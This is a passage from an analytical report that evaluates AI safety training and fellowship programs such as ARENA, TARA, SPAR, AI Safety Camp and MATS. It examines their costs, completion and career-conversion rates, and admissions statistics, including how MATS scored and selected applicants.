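ARENA does not appear to have published any follow-up of a cohort a year or more after the course. It surveys participants just before the first day and on the last day. In a call for applicants, ARENA (2025) names places its alumni have gone, including MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no numbers. ARENA is in touch with some alumni who now work in the field, because they give career advice to current participants. Finding the rest should be feasible, because the fourth to seventh cohorts had only 117 people in total and the fourth finished in October 2024.

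The lack of a follow-up matters most for judging value for money. A reader commenting on the report on the fourth cohort complained that they could not compare the course with other programs without knowing what it had cost. They also objected to ARENA calling the course a "comparatively low-cost" way for people to test whether safety work suits them, because five weeks with all expenses paid did not seem cheap next to a hackathon, which typically takes a weekend.

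ARENA replied that it was confident the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, but did not give a cost. It argued that it selects able people and pays only for their travel and accommodation, and that 4 of the 33 participants had moved straight into safety roles while 24 more were pursuing them. It added that it gives people weeks of training, rather than the first exposure a hackathon provides. Two participants had become less sure that the field was right for them, which ARENA considered low attrition.

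Another reader then pointed to a grant of £245,895 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and asked whether that was the cost of the round. ARENA does not appear to have answered. If the grant paid only for this cohort, the course cost about £7,450 per participant and £61,000 per confirmed job. The cost per job is only meaningful if the course led to the jobs, and the same reader wondered how four people had completed full hiring processes in about a month. Some of them may have had their offers already, as most did in the next cohort. The cost per participant is more useful, and a funder could compare it with that of other training courses if ARENA confirmed it.

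### TARA

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, serves people who cannot leave a job, degree or family for five weeks in London. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne every Saturday for 14 weeks, from March to May 2025. Participants also studied on their own for nearly three and a half hours a week, with remote help from a teaching assistant. At this pace, ARENA's full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left out parts of it, including reinforcement learning.

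TARA selected 21 of its 46 applicants from their written applications, without interviews or a coding test. Nineteen finished, meaning they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. That is 90% of those who started and 41% of those who applied. To discourage people from quitting, TARA took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and gave A$165 back to those who finished. The 90% completion rate is high for a course that takes up every Saturday for three months, but TARA cannot tell how much the deposit contributed.

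All 19 finishers answered the final survey. On average they put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8%, and nine put it at 30% or lower. If these estimates are accurate, about 11 of the 19 would not have finished without TARA. That slightly overstates TARA's effect, because the question was about the whole curriculum and TARA taught only part of it. But the finishers may also have overestimated their chances of finishing alone. People tend to be optimistic about their own persistence, and few stayed with the Georgia Tech group's self-study program, which also used ARENA's materials.

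ARENA instead asks its participants how long the material would have taken them to learn alone. The eighth cohort's average answer was 9.6 weeks, which suggests the course saved them four to five weeks. That assumes they would have finished alone, and TARA's participants doubted they would have finished their own course's material that way. One participant in ARENA's eighth cohort similarly wrote that the main benefit was the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

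TARA cost A$18,880, or A$899 (roughly £430) per participant. An organiser later added a note to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* explaining that the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise be much higher. TARA also had free venues and did not need to house anyone. It is surely cheaper than ARENA, but by less than the factor of 17 between the two published figures.

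### Motivation and careers

In TARA's final survey, 15 of the 19 participants said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before the course, including six who were much more motivated. One was less motivated because the material had been hard. TARA lists the 15 under the heading "Career Impact". It gave the share as 89% when it advertised its next round, but 15 of 19 is 79%.

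Motivated people still have to find an employer or funder, and many do not. In ARENA's seventh cohort, 28 of the 29 participants were in hiring processes, applying or planning to apply, and none reported a confirmed full-time job. The question also measures change in motivation rather than commitment, so someone who goes from indifferent to mildly curious counts as more motivated, while someone who arrived and stayed determined to enter the field does not. Participants also answered just after finishing a course they had enjoyed, when enthusiasm is probably at its highest.

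By the time of TARA's first report, one participant had accepted a place on a research program and three had part-time safety roles. TARA attributes those roles directly to experience from the participants' projects, so the roles probably began after the course did. These four people make up 21% of finishers, and the three with roles make up 16%.

Six months after the course, TARA found that 29% had gone on to further fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles. It does not state how many people these figures cover. The denominator could be 14 or 17 respondents, or all 21 people who started, but not the 19 who finished, because five of 19 is 26% and six is 32%. TARA also does not state whether anyone counts in both groups, so the share with at least one of these outcomes could be from 29% to 58%.

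TARA (2026) reported that after a year, 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked from 2025 (60%) had secured a fellowship or a safety role. This figure leaves out four other graduates. The rate for all 19 would be 47% if none of those four had secured either, and 68% if all of them had. If the four did no better than the tracked graduates, the rate would be between 47% and 60%. Few training programs in the field publish enough data to calculate bounds this narrow.

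The 60% figure combines jobs with further training. TARA's examples of further fellowships include SPAR, which is part-time, so a graduate who did three months of SPAR and then returned to an unrelated job would count the same as one who joined a safety organisation. TARA also hasn't published how many of the 21 already had safety work, or an offer of it, when they started, and ARENA's figures show how much that can matter.

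*Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos's 2024 grant proposal, set a stricter test for the course: at least 80% of participants would finish, and more than 50% would move into safety roles within 12 months. TARA easily met the completion target. To meet the jobs target, at least 10 of the 19 finishers would have needed safety roles, and TARA knows of only nine who had either a role or a fellowship. It could still have met the target if nearly all nine had roles and some of the four finishers unaccounted for did too. That seems unlikely, since at six months as many people had gone into fellowships as into roles.

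The next follow-up should be more informative because TARA has grown quickly. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports that TARA accepted about 75 people across six Asia-Pacific cities for its first round of 2026.

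## Part-time research projects: SPAR and AI Safety Camp

Some of TARA's graduates went on to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. In SPAR, as in the older AI Safety Camp, small teams work part-time and online for about three months on a project that a more experienced person has proposed. Neither program has a curriculum, and participants learn by running experiments or writing policy papers.

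SPAR publishes detailed acceptance rates but little about what its participants did later. An outside firm traced the careers of 101 former AI Safety Camp participants, but their camps ended several years ago.

### How SPAR selects people

SPAR started at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2023 with about a dozen projects. Kairos, a nonprofit that also supports university AI safety groups, later took it over. Mentors write the application questions, choose whom to accept and can reject every applicant, according to SPAR's information for prospective mentors. They supervise their mentees for 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR requires regular written reports. Mentees receive no stipend, though Kairos' 2026 job advert *Head of SPAR* mentions stipends as an idea under consideration.

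SPAR has grown quickly. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025. It expected to accept over 200 mentees that autumn (SPAR, 2025), and Kairos reports that it accepted 309. Kairos (2026) expected "well over 500" in the latest round, after applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months.

| Round | Projects | Applicants | Mentees | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | unpublished | 309 | between 13% and 33% |
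| Spring 2026 | over 130 | about 2,400 | over 400 | about 17% |
| Autumn 2026 | unpublished | about 6,000 | over 500 (expected) | about 9% |

The last two rates assume that Kairos's application figures count people, rather than counting each application to a project separately. That seems likely, because 2,400 applications spread over 130 projects would average only 18 each, and one project in autumn 2025 received 249. The acceptance rate has roughly halved, but a given applicant's chances have probably fallen by less. Kairos reports that many of the new applications are weaker and that the number of strong ones has risen more slowly than the total.

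The range for autumn 2025 comes from SPAR's *Advice for applying*, which gives acceptance rates by the number of projects a person applied to. The last column below is calculated from those rates.

| Projects applied to | Share of people accepted | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 7–13% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4–7% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 4–6% |

SPAR's rates are per person. Someone who applied to eight projects and got into one counts as one success out of one, where a rate per application would count one success out of eight. If each application has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, a person who sends *n* of them gets at least one place with probability

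1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For someone who sent four applications, setting this equal to 20% gives a *p* of about 5%. The table has ranges because SPAR groups together people who sent different numbers of applications.

The people who applied most widely therefore did worse on each application, or at best no better. If every application had a 9% chance, roughly the first group's rate, a person who sent eight would get in 53% of the time instead of 33%. One likely reason is that mentors want similar things, so an applicant rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next. People also tend to apply first to the projects that suit them best, so their later applications are poorer matches.

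SPAR uses these rates to advise people to apply to many projects. That is sensible, since each application is another chance, but the jump from 13% to 33% probably overstates the benefit. People who submit six or more applications may be keener, have more free time, or have skills that more projects need, such as experience in training models. They might well have beaten 13% with only two applications. If their chance with two would have been 25%, the extra applications raised it by 8 percentage points, not 20. SPAR has not published anything on applicants' experience or commitment that would show how much of the jump comes from the extra applications.

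Applying to less popular projects may improve an applicant's chances as much as applying to more projects. The least popular project in autumn 2025 had five applications, though the weaker competition would not have helped an applicant who lacked the skills the project needed.

### What SPAR mentees did next

SPAR presumably knows from its written reports which mentees finish, but it does not appear to publish a completion rate. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* states that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, but gives no count. The Kairos homepage from autumn 2025 lists over 50 publications and over 800 people supported through SPAR. About 490 of them took part before that autumn. At the autumn's ratio of four mentees to a project, they would have worked on roughly 125 projects. Fifty publications would then be about 40% of the number of projects, which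 is less than "most". Kairos may have left preprints out of its total, or counted mentors among the people supported.

The only career figure covers all of Kairos's programs together. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken part in at least one program and then got a full-time role at a core AI safety organisation. An AI agent searched for everyone in the program records, and staff checked each match by hand. According to the job advert, the programs have trained over 1,000 people, so the conversion rate is 8% or less. Even if all 80 had been SPAR mentees, they would be at most 10% of the 800, and some surely came through Pathfinder, Kairos's program for people who run student groups.

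This rate is low partly because the count leaves out anyone the search missed, and because staff accepted only organisations they considered committed to AI safety, a much stricter test than BlueDot's "impactful roles". Also, about 700 people joined SPAR in the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 rounds alone, and few of them had had a year to find a job.

Kairos believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of the 80. It points out that many had attended no other organisation's programs, and that it surveys participants before and after. It has not published the survey results or the size of the fraction.

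Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now take 5 to 9 months to begin having an impact, compared with 1 to 3 years when Kairos started. For SPAR, this group is roughly the top 10% of mentees, so the estimate doesn't show how long a typical mentee takes.

### Who took part in Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 as an in-person programme and moved online in 2020. Teams now work from January to April on projects that the organisers have already selected (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The research leads are often fairly new to the field themselves. Linda Linsefors, an organiser, says that accepting less experienced leads lets the camp take many more participants.

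AI Safety Camp is also easier to get into than SPAR. Its tenth edition, in 2025, received 405 applications, 65% more than the ninth, which implies that the ninth received about 245. The ninth had 130 participants besides the research leads, so it accepted roughly half of its applicants. An early participant recalls an acceptance rate of 80% in 2018.

In January 2024, Arb Research published an impact assessment of the camp by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin. It is the main outside evaluation of what an AI safety program's alumni went on to do, but it is not fully independent. The camp's organisers commissioned it for $10,000, and Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and the organisers could comment on a draft, although Arb states that Holton carried out the investigation independently.

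Arb disclosed all of this, but the overlap extends to the survey data. Leech, a director of the firm that counted the responses, was one of the few respondents who called the camp pivotal to their career. Based on that answer, the assessment names Leech as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced.

Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 (about 10%) responded. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) said that their current work or side projects related to AI safety, a definition loose enough to include a software engineer who spends an occasional weekend on a safety project. Depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered, the share among all participants could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, so the survey is almost no help in estimating how many alumni work in the field.

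Arb recognised the problem and looked up 101 participants itself, all from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose these camps because all three were online and enough time had passed for participants to publish. Arb counted someone as a new researcher if they had no publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed from it.

| What Arb counted | People | Share |
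|---|---|---|
| Any writing on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 of 101 | 66% |
| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| First publication, and no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Survey: the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Survey: the camp was a nudge | 8 of 24 | 33% |

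### From 21% to 8%

The 21% is the closest figure to a conversion rate, but its denominator includes people who had already published and so could not count as new. At most 27 of the 101 had already published (the 48 with publications minus the 21 whose first came later), so the rate among people who had not published before is between 21% and 28%.

Publishing is also an imperfect measure of whether someone works in AI safety. Someone who joined a policy organisation or wrote code for a safety team might never publish, and someone who published one paper and then returned to an old career would still count. Arb accepted publications on AI in general, so some of the 21 may have done capabilities work.

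Arb then tried to estimate how many of the 21 changed career because of the camp. It excluded 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, leaving 8 who had "plausibly" changed direction. Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find clear exceptions. One of the 8 was Fabien Roger, who by then worked at Redwood Research.

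The filter is crude because it excludes everyone who already had research experience, even if the camp helped them, and counts everyone else who later published, even if they didn't need the camp. Arb warns that the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety and might have entered the field anyway. The true number could be above or below eight, depending on whether the filter wrongly excludes more people than it wrongly counts.

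From the 8% and the survey, Arb predicted that future camps would convert 5 to 10% of participants, with 70% confidence. With only eight people, chance alone leaves a wider range, of about 4 to 15% at the usual 95% level. The camps also varied. Remmelt Ellen, another organiser, considers the third and fourth camps the worst, because they had little money and the fourth had to move online in a hurry when COVID-19 struck. The fourth is one of the three Arb studied, so better-run camps may have done better. On the other hand, Arb's survey answers point to a lower rate if one makes the most pessimistic assumption. With no conversions among the people who did not reply, the 4 who called the camp pivotal are 1.6% of participants. (Elsewhere the assessment puts their number at 5, or 2%.)

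### The cost of a new researcher

Arb combined the 5 to 10% rate with a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and an assumed 100 participants. A new researcher then costs between $6,000 (smallest budget, highest rate) and $60,000 (largest budget, lowest rate). Arb's summary gives the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000.

Arb compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants to individuals. The fund pays $53,000 for a year of "upskilling", in which a person studies to become a researcher. Even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, the camp would usually cost less per researcher.

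That comparison makes the camp look better than it should, because $12,000 to $30,000 rarely covers the full cost of a person's path into AI safety. One commenter on the assessment started with the camp, then took BlueDot's course, attended two rounds of MATS and lived on a research grant for about a year, with more than eight months of funding left. Arb's method would count only the camp's share of that cost. It also leaves out team members' unpaid hours.

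Another exchange in the comments shows how much the camp's estimated cost-effectiveness can change with assumptions about a new researcher's value, even without new information about the camp. Holton assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten years of research, which gave 333 research-years per million dollars. A reader objected that the Center for AI Safety model Holton was borrowing from discounts future work by 20% a year and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton corrected for both and arrived at about 75, adding that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the figure again.

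### Kidd's reply

Arb counted only people who would not otherwise have joined the field. Ryan Kidd, then co-director of MATS, responded that much of the program's value comes from speeding up people who might join anyway but would take significantly longer to become competent. Without a fellowship, he said, junior researchers would apply for grants and move to a city with many safety researchers, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails".

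Linsefors agreed that this describes applicants to MATS, but not applicants to the camp. The camp is part-time and online, so it attracts people with jobs who want to try some research on the side. Without the camp, most of them would presumably have kept their jobs and done less safety research, or none. She also rejected Kidd's view that each program in the pipeline prepares people for the next, because the camp's participants are at every stage and some former research leads come back as team members.

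Neither of them had data on what rejected applicants did. Kidd later said that a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job is the best option for many people rejected by AI safety programs and employers, which also suggests a different answer. Someone who takes that route might enter the field years later or not at all, in which case a fellowship would do more than save a few months of emailing mentors.

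Kidd is right that a count of new researchers misses part of a program's effect, and this is true of the camp too. Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab grew out of a camp project, guesses that finding full-time work in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. But speeding people up probably matters less for the camp than for MATS. If each of the 4 survey respondents who called the camp pivotal does five additional years of safety work, and each of the 8 who called it a nudge starts six months sooner, the first group adds 20 years of work and the second adds 4. Earlier starts could easily add more than new entrants at a fellowship where nearly everyone was already going to join the field.

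Kidd's other main objection was to the choice Arb posed between funding an existing researcher for about $80,000 a year and creating a new one for about $40,000. (The $40,000 is higher than the range in Arb's summary.) Kidd called this a false equivalence, since a new researcher still needs a salary and an established one had to learn somewhere. He also thought the field lacked mentors more than money.

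This is a fair criticism of Arb's tentative conclusion that creating researchers is a slightly better use of funds. If the same funder has to support the newcomer afterwards, the first year costs $120,000, not $40,000. Arb had acknowledged that its answer depends on who pays later, and Holton accepted that programs at different stages can't be cleanly compared by cost per researcher. The estimate that 5 to 10% of participants change direction does not depend on this comparison, so Kidd's criticism does not affect it.

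### Newer figures from the camp

Arb's data describe people who joined the camp when the field was much smaller and few other programs existed. Nobody appears to have repeated Arb's work for later editions, and the camp's own reports give totals instead of rates. For its 2025 fundraiser, the camp counted 43 alumni jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations that alumni had founded. 43 people would be about 11% of the 379 participants in Arb's data (249) and the ninth camp (130).

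That percentage could be too low or too high. The organisers list only positions they know of, and leave out PhD students and independent researchers. But one person may have held several of the jobs, and the 43 must include founders, because the list has only 29 ordinary jobs and at least 16 founders. The list also includes positions at OpenAI, which the organisers consider harmful on balance, so the camp's record of placing people in AI safety counts jobs they would rather nobody took.

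AI Safety Camp reports that projects in its tenth edition led to papers and follow-up grants and helped some team members move into full-time safety work, but it doesn't say how many. In its fundraiser for the twelfth edition, it asks for $126,000 to cover basic costs. If that edition has as many team members as the ninth and Arb's 5 to 10% rate still holds, each new researcher would cost about $9,700 to $19,400. The rate may well have changed, since participants can now choose from many other programs and some would have entered the field through one of those.

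## Applying to a research fellowship: the MATS admissions figures

Full-time fellowships are much harder to get into than AI Safety Camp. The best documented is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which now rejects more than nine in ten applicants. Its fellowships last about three months and include a stipend and free housing. Fellows join a "stream", which is either a single mentor or a research team that supervises several fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that round, the largest so far.

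The detailed admissions figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of five MATS cohorts. It was meant to help plan the next round of admissions and is hosted on a separate website from MATS's own. It should be read as internal notes rather than an official publication. The tables are reasonably consistent with MATS's public statements, but the commentary contradicts the tables in several places, so the tables deserve more trust.

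### The summer 2026 round

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts:

| Stage reached | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous stage | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% | A language model |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% | Language-model scores and a cut-off |
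| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% | The streams |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% | The streams |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% | The streams' rankings and the number of places |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and 1,187 people fell below the cut-off, more than at all the other steps combined. The remaining 804 people could apply to particular streams. The streams engaged 519 of them, usually by inviting them to a work test or an interview, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS offered places to 126 of these and waitlisted the other 63.

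Most applicants are therefore eliminated before any mentor considers them. The mentors were more selective than the scoring, though, leaving 76% of the applicants who reached their streams unranked, while the scoring removed 60% of those who reached it.

For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models and attracted most of the applicants, the score combined three parts:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

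Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20). Yet the streams working on interpretability weighted it heavily in their own selection. A strong mathematician with little engineering experience could miss the cut-off and never be considered by the streams most likely to accept them. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to their chosen streams, so someone with an excellent record in a distant field lost 40% of their research score.

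Offer rates by track ranged from 6.4% for people who chose the empirical track (107 of 1,683) to 2.2% for those who chose compute infrastructure (6 of 277). These groups overlap because people could choose several tracks, and an offer counts under each one they chose. According to the commentary, compute infrastructure had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but in the table its rate is lower at every stage.

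### One program, several acceptance rates

For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to Kidd, who is now its co-executive director. Both rates count the same fellows, so only about 61% of the people who started the process finished it (4.3% divided by 7%).

The work involved probably explains much of that drop-off. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test.

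In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from about January 2026, Kidd gave similar figures and suggested focusing on the 7%. That makes sense for applicants who are sure they will finish, but it leaves out everyone who gave up partway.

It is unclear whether MATS became harder to enter between summer 2025 and summer 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 completed applications for 2025. A 7% acceptance rate would mean about 100 of those applicants got in, roughly the size of the cohort, so "completed" seems to mean that the applicant finished every stage. The 2026 count includes people whom MATS screened out before they could apply to a stream, so for that year "completed" can only mean that they finished the first form. The 2026 acceptance rate of 5.7% is a rise if the comparable 2025 figure is 4.3%,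 but a fall if it is 7%. Counting only the 804 people who reached the mentors' stage in 2026 gives a rate of 15.7%, but by then scoring had removed most of the weaker applicants, which it had not done in 2025.

MATS has become more selective on any of these denominators. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. The number of applicants per place rose from about three to between 14 and 23 in three years.

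### Returning applicants

About a quarter of the applicants in summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these repeat applicants (86 of 567), compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants (102 of 1,633).

The mentors' rankings contributed at least as much to this gap as the early steps did, judging by the figures in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* About 49% of returning applicants reached the mentors' stage, against 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Among those who reached it, empirical streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.8. The accompanying commentary, however, attributes most of the overall gap to the early steps and suggests that mentors did not see the two groups very differently.

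Applying a second time may help, since people learn how the form works and have another year to develop their research. But returning applicants may also have been stronger from the start, because someone who narrowly missed a place has more reason to try again than someone who was rejected at the first screen. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got, and it cannot separate the two explanations without those details.

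Rejection letters rarely distinguish near misses from people who applied to the wrong kind of program. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reviewed letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost all of them encourage people to reapply, which is better advice for near misses. At MATS, even among returning applicants, 85% did not make any stream's list.

Because people can reapply, a rate per round also understates how many eventually get in. If everyone tried twice, with a 6.2% chance of a ranking the first time and 15.2% the second, about 20% would get one at least once. The real figure would be lower if the people who never reapply are weaker applicants.

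### Prior experience in AI safety

If each stage of the pipeline prepares people for the next, as Kidd believes, applicants who have done more in AI safety should have better chances at MATS. The application form asked about previous kinds of involvement, such as a structured course, a research program or work with a safety organisation. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether the number of kinds an applicant reported predicted a ranking.

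The analysis reports its results as AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher value on a measure than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. A measure that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

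| Measure | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of prior safety engagement | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |
| Length of prior engagement (1,235 applicants) | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |
| Composite score | 0.82 | not reported in the overview |

The number of kinds of engagement was barely better than chance as a predictor. The composite score did far better, with an AUC of 0.82, but that figure is partly circular because applicants needed a high composite score to reach the streams. Among applicants at the mentors' stage, the score's AUC was 0.68.

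An AUC of 0.525 is good evidence against treating the stages as a checklist, but weak evidence against the value of the stages themselves, partly because the measure is crude. A weekend course counts the same as a three-month one, and someone who did one serious research project scores lower than someone who dabbled in three different things.

The people who take courses also differ from those who don't. Suppose that courses raise a beginner's chance of a ranking from 2% to 6%, and that experienced machine-learning researchers have a 6% chance without them. If every beginner takes courses and no researcher does, both groups will be ranked equally often, so taking courses won't predict a ranking even though it tripled the beginners' chances.

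A more useful test would compare applicants who had done SPAR or ARENA with similar applicants who had not, but a bug in the form prevented this. People who ticked "research program" saw the follow-up questions about courses, and people who ticked courses saw the ones about research programs, so the answers about specific programs are unreliable.

The other measures suggest how earlier stages might help. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS compared the result with its own order. Streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with MATS and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. An introductory course could plausibly teach that order, though people who already think this way may be more likely to apply with strong credentials. Among the types of reference, a letter from someone at an AI safety organisation most strongly predicted being ranked, and part-time projects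 are one way to meet such a person.

Kidd gives similar advice in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He recommends a basic course, because some streams expect applicants to know the main concepts, and lists SPAR, ARENA and other fellowships as useful experience. But he puts more weight on finished research and a strong reference. An applicant who can get both at a university may have little need for the earlier stages.

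### Mentors' ratings and the people MATS rejected

Selection would be easier to defend if applications showed which applicants would do well as fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application data from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave those fellows. The data included coding-test scores, education and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like publications and motivation. The paper reports the result as R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for. An R² of 0 means predictions from the data are no better than guessing the average rating for everyone, and an R² of 1 means they match every rating exactly.

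The three R² values were 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26, from 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The commentary summarises them as less than 25%, which is true only of the first. But even the higher values probably overstate how predictive the applications were. With *k* unrelated predictors and *n* people, chance alone produces an average R² of *k*/(*n* − 1). The later two models used at least seven predictors, so chance would have produced average values of at least about 0.11 and 0.13.

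Across three cohorts, scores on the coding test predicted who got in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

A measure can separate strong applicants from very weak ones even if it can't rank the strong ones, so these results don't show that MATS might as well choose at random. Only people who got in have mentor ratings, and because they all passed the same selection, they resemble one another far more than applicants as a whole do. The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors' scores on four qualities mostly moved together, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression. A fellow's performance also depends on the project and the mentor.

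Streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the applicants they saw, all of whom had scored above the cut-off. They would presumably have ranked even fewer of the 1,187 applicants below it, so letting all of those applicants through would probably not have changed the cohort much. That doesn't prove that the 1,187 would have made poor researchers, since the mentors may overlook the same strengths that the scoring system misses.

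At least one stream ranked each of the 63 people on the waiting list, so MATS could have made 50% more offers to people its mentors had already ranked. These near misses could also serve as a comparison group for measuring what the fellowship adds. Another 330 people reached a test, interview or similar stage, but no stream ranked them. Some were surely close to the standard, but the counts do not show how many.

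Luck and fit seem to matter a good deal for applicants near the admissions cutoff. After MATS rejected yeedrag, two other full-time fellowships, Astra in Berkeley and ERA in Cambridge, made offers. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes applying to seven programs and being rejected by several before getting into MATS. That fellow's team later gave the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium. Both writers eventually got in somewhere, but people who are rejected everywhere are less likely to write about it.

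In its 2023 round, ERA interviewed the 80 applicants with the best written applications, and the interviews changed their ranking considerably. If ERA had selected on written applications alone, it would have picked a rather different cohort.

### Acceptance rates at other full-time fellowships

Few other fellowships publish a full count of applicants by stage. Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, estimated its acceptance rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and at around 3% in its call for summer 2026. It puts the rate for similar programs between 1% and 5%. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek reports from her own research that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

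| Fellowship | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% or about 7% | Initial applicants, or those who completed every stage |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| Pivotal, 2025–26 | 3–3.5% | Pivotal's own estimates |
| ERA, summer 2023 | 4.9% or 5.6% | 31 fellows from 631 applications, or from 556 people |
| ERA, winter 2026 | about 1% | Hearsay from one successful applicant |
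| Anthropic Fellows | about 2% | Kidd's recollection of another organisation's figure |

ERA's 2023 figures are solid but dated. The program then covered climate change, nuclear war and biosecurity as well as AI, and fewer than half of the applications were for AI projects. ERA now invites about the top 20% of candidates to a first interview, according to its *About the Fellowship*. The 1% acceptance rate is harder to believe. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, so a 1% rate would require at least 3,000 applicants, well above the number who applied to MATS, which is larger and better known.

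Anthropic does not give an acceptance rate for its four-month fellowship. It takes applications continuously, so to calculate a rate it would first have to decide which applicants belong to which cohort. The 2% figure comes from a passing remark by Kidd, contrasting it with the higher rate at MATS.

MATS and Anthropic are therefore not clearly easier or harder to enter than Pivotal and ERA. The better-documented rates are so close that changing the denominator can reverse their order, as the two MATS figures for 2025 show. These rates are all well below SPAR's, which is roughly 9 to 17%.

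A low rate also says little about whether a particular person should apply. Pivotal suggests estimating the value of an application as

*P* × (*F* + *I* − *A*) + *V* − *C*

Here *P* is the chance of success, *F* the stipend and benefits, *I* the non-monetary value of the experience, and *A* the income the person would give up. *V* is a small allowance for what they learn by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and *C* is the cost of their time. One of Pivotal's invented applicants is a student with a 2% chance who would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. Pivotal sets *F* at £7,500, *I* at £8,000 and *C* at £80, so applying is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. Another is a professional with a 10% chance who would give up £16,000, values the experience at £10,000 and whose time costs £180. Applying is worth −£20 to the professional, less than to the student despite the higher chance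 of success.

A reader objected that many applicants are choosing between this application and another, rather than between applying and free time, and that most of them probably have almost no chance while a few have a good one. The second point fits the MATS data, where the streams ranked hardly any applicants with low composite scores. If a program has a 3.5% admission rate, most applicants' true chance may be closer to zero, and they have no reliable way to tell which group they are in.

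### Whether entry is getting harder

The same reader had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year. Pivotal disagreed, guessing that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed "largely constant" for about two years because places had grown along with interest. Its own places grew from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Pivotal thought the strongest fellows had got even better, but the last person admitted was about as good as before.

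Fellowship places have multiplied. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. MATS moved from two rounds a year to three in 2026. MATS could perhaps grow faster still, since according to Kidd it accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022.

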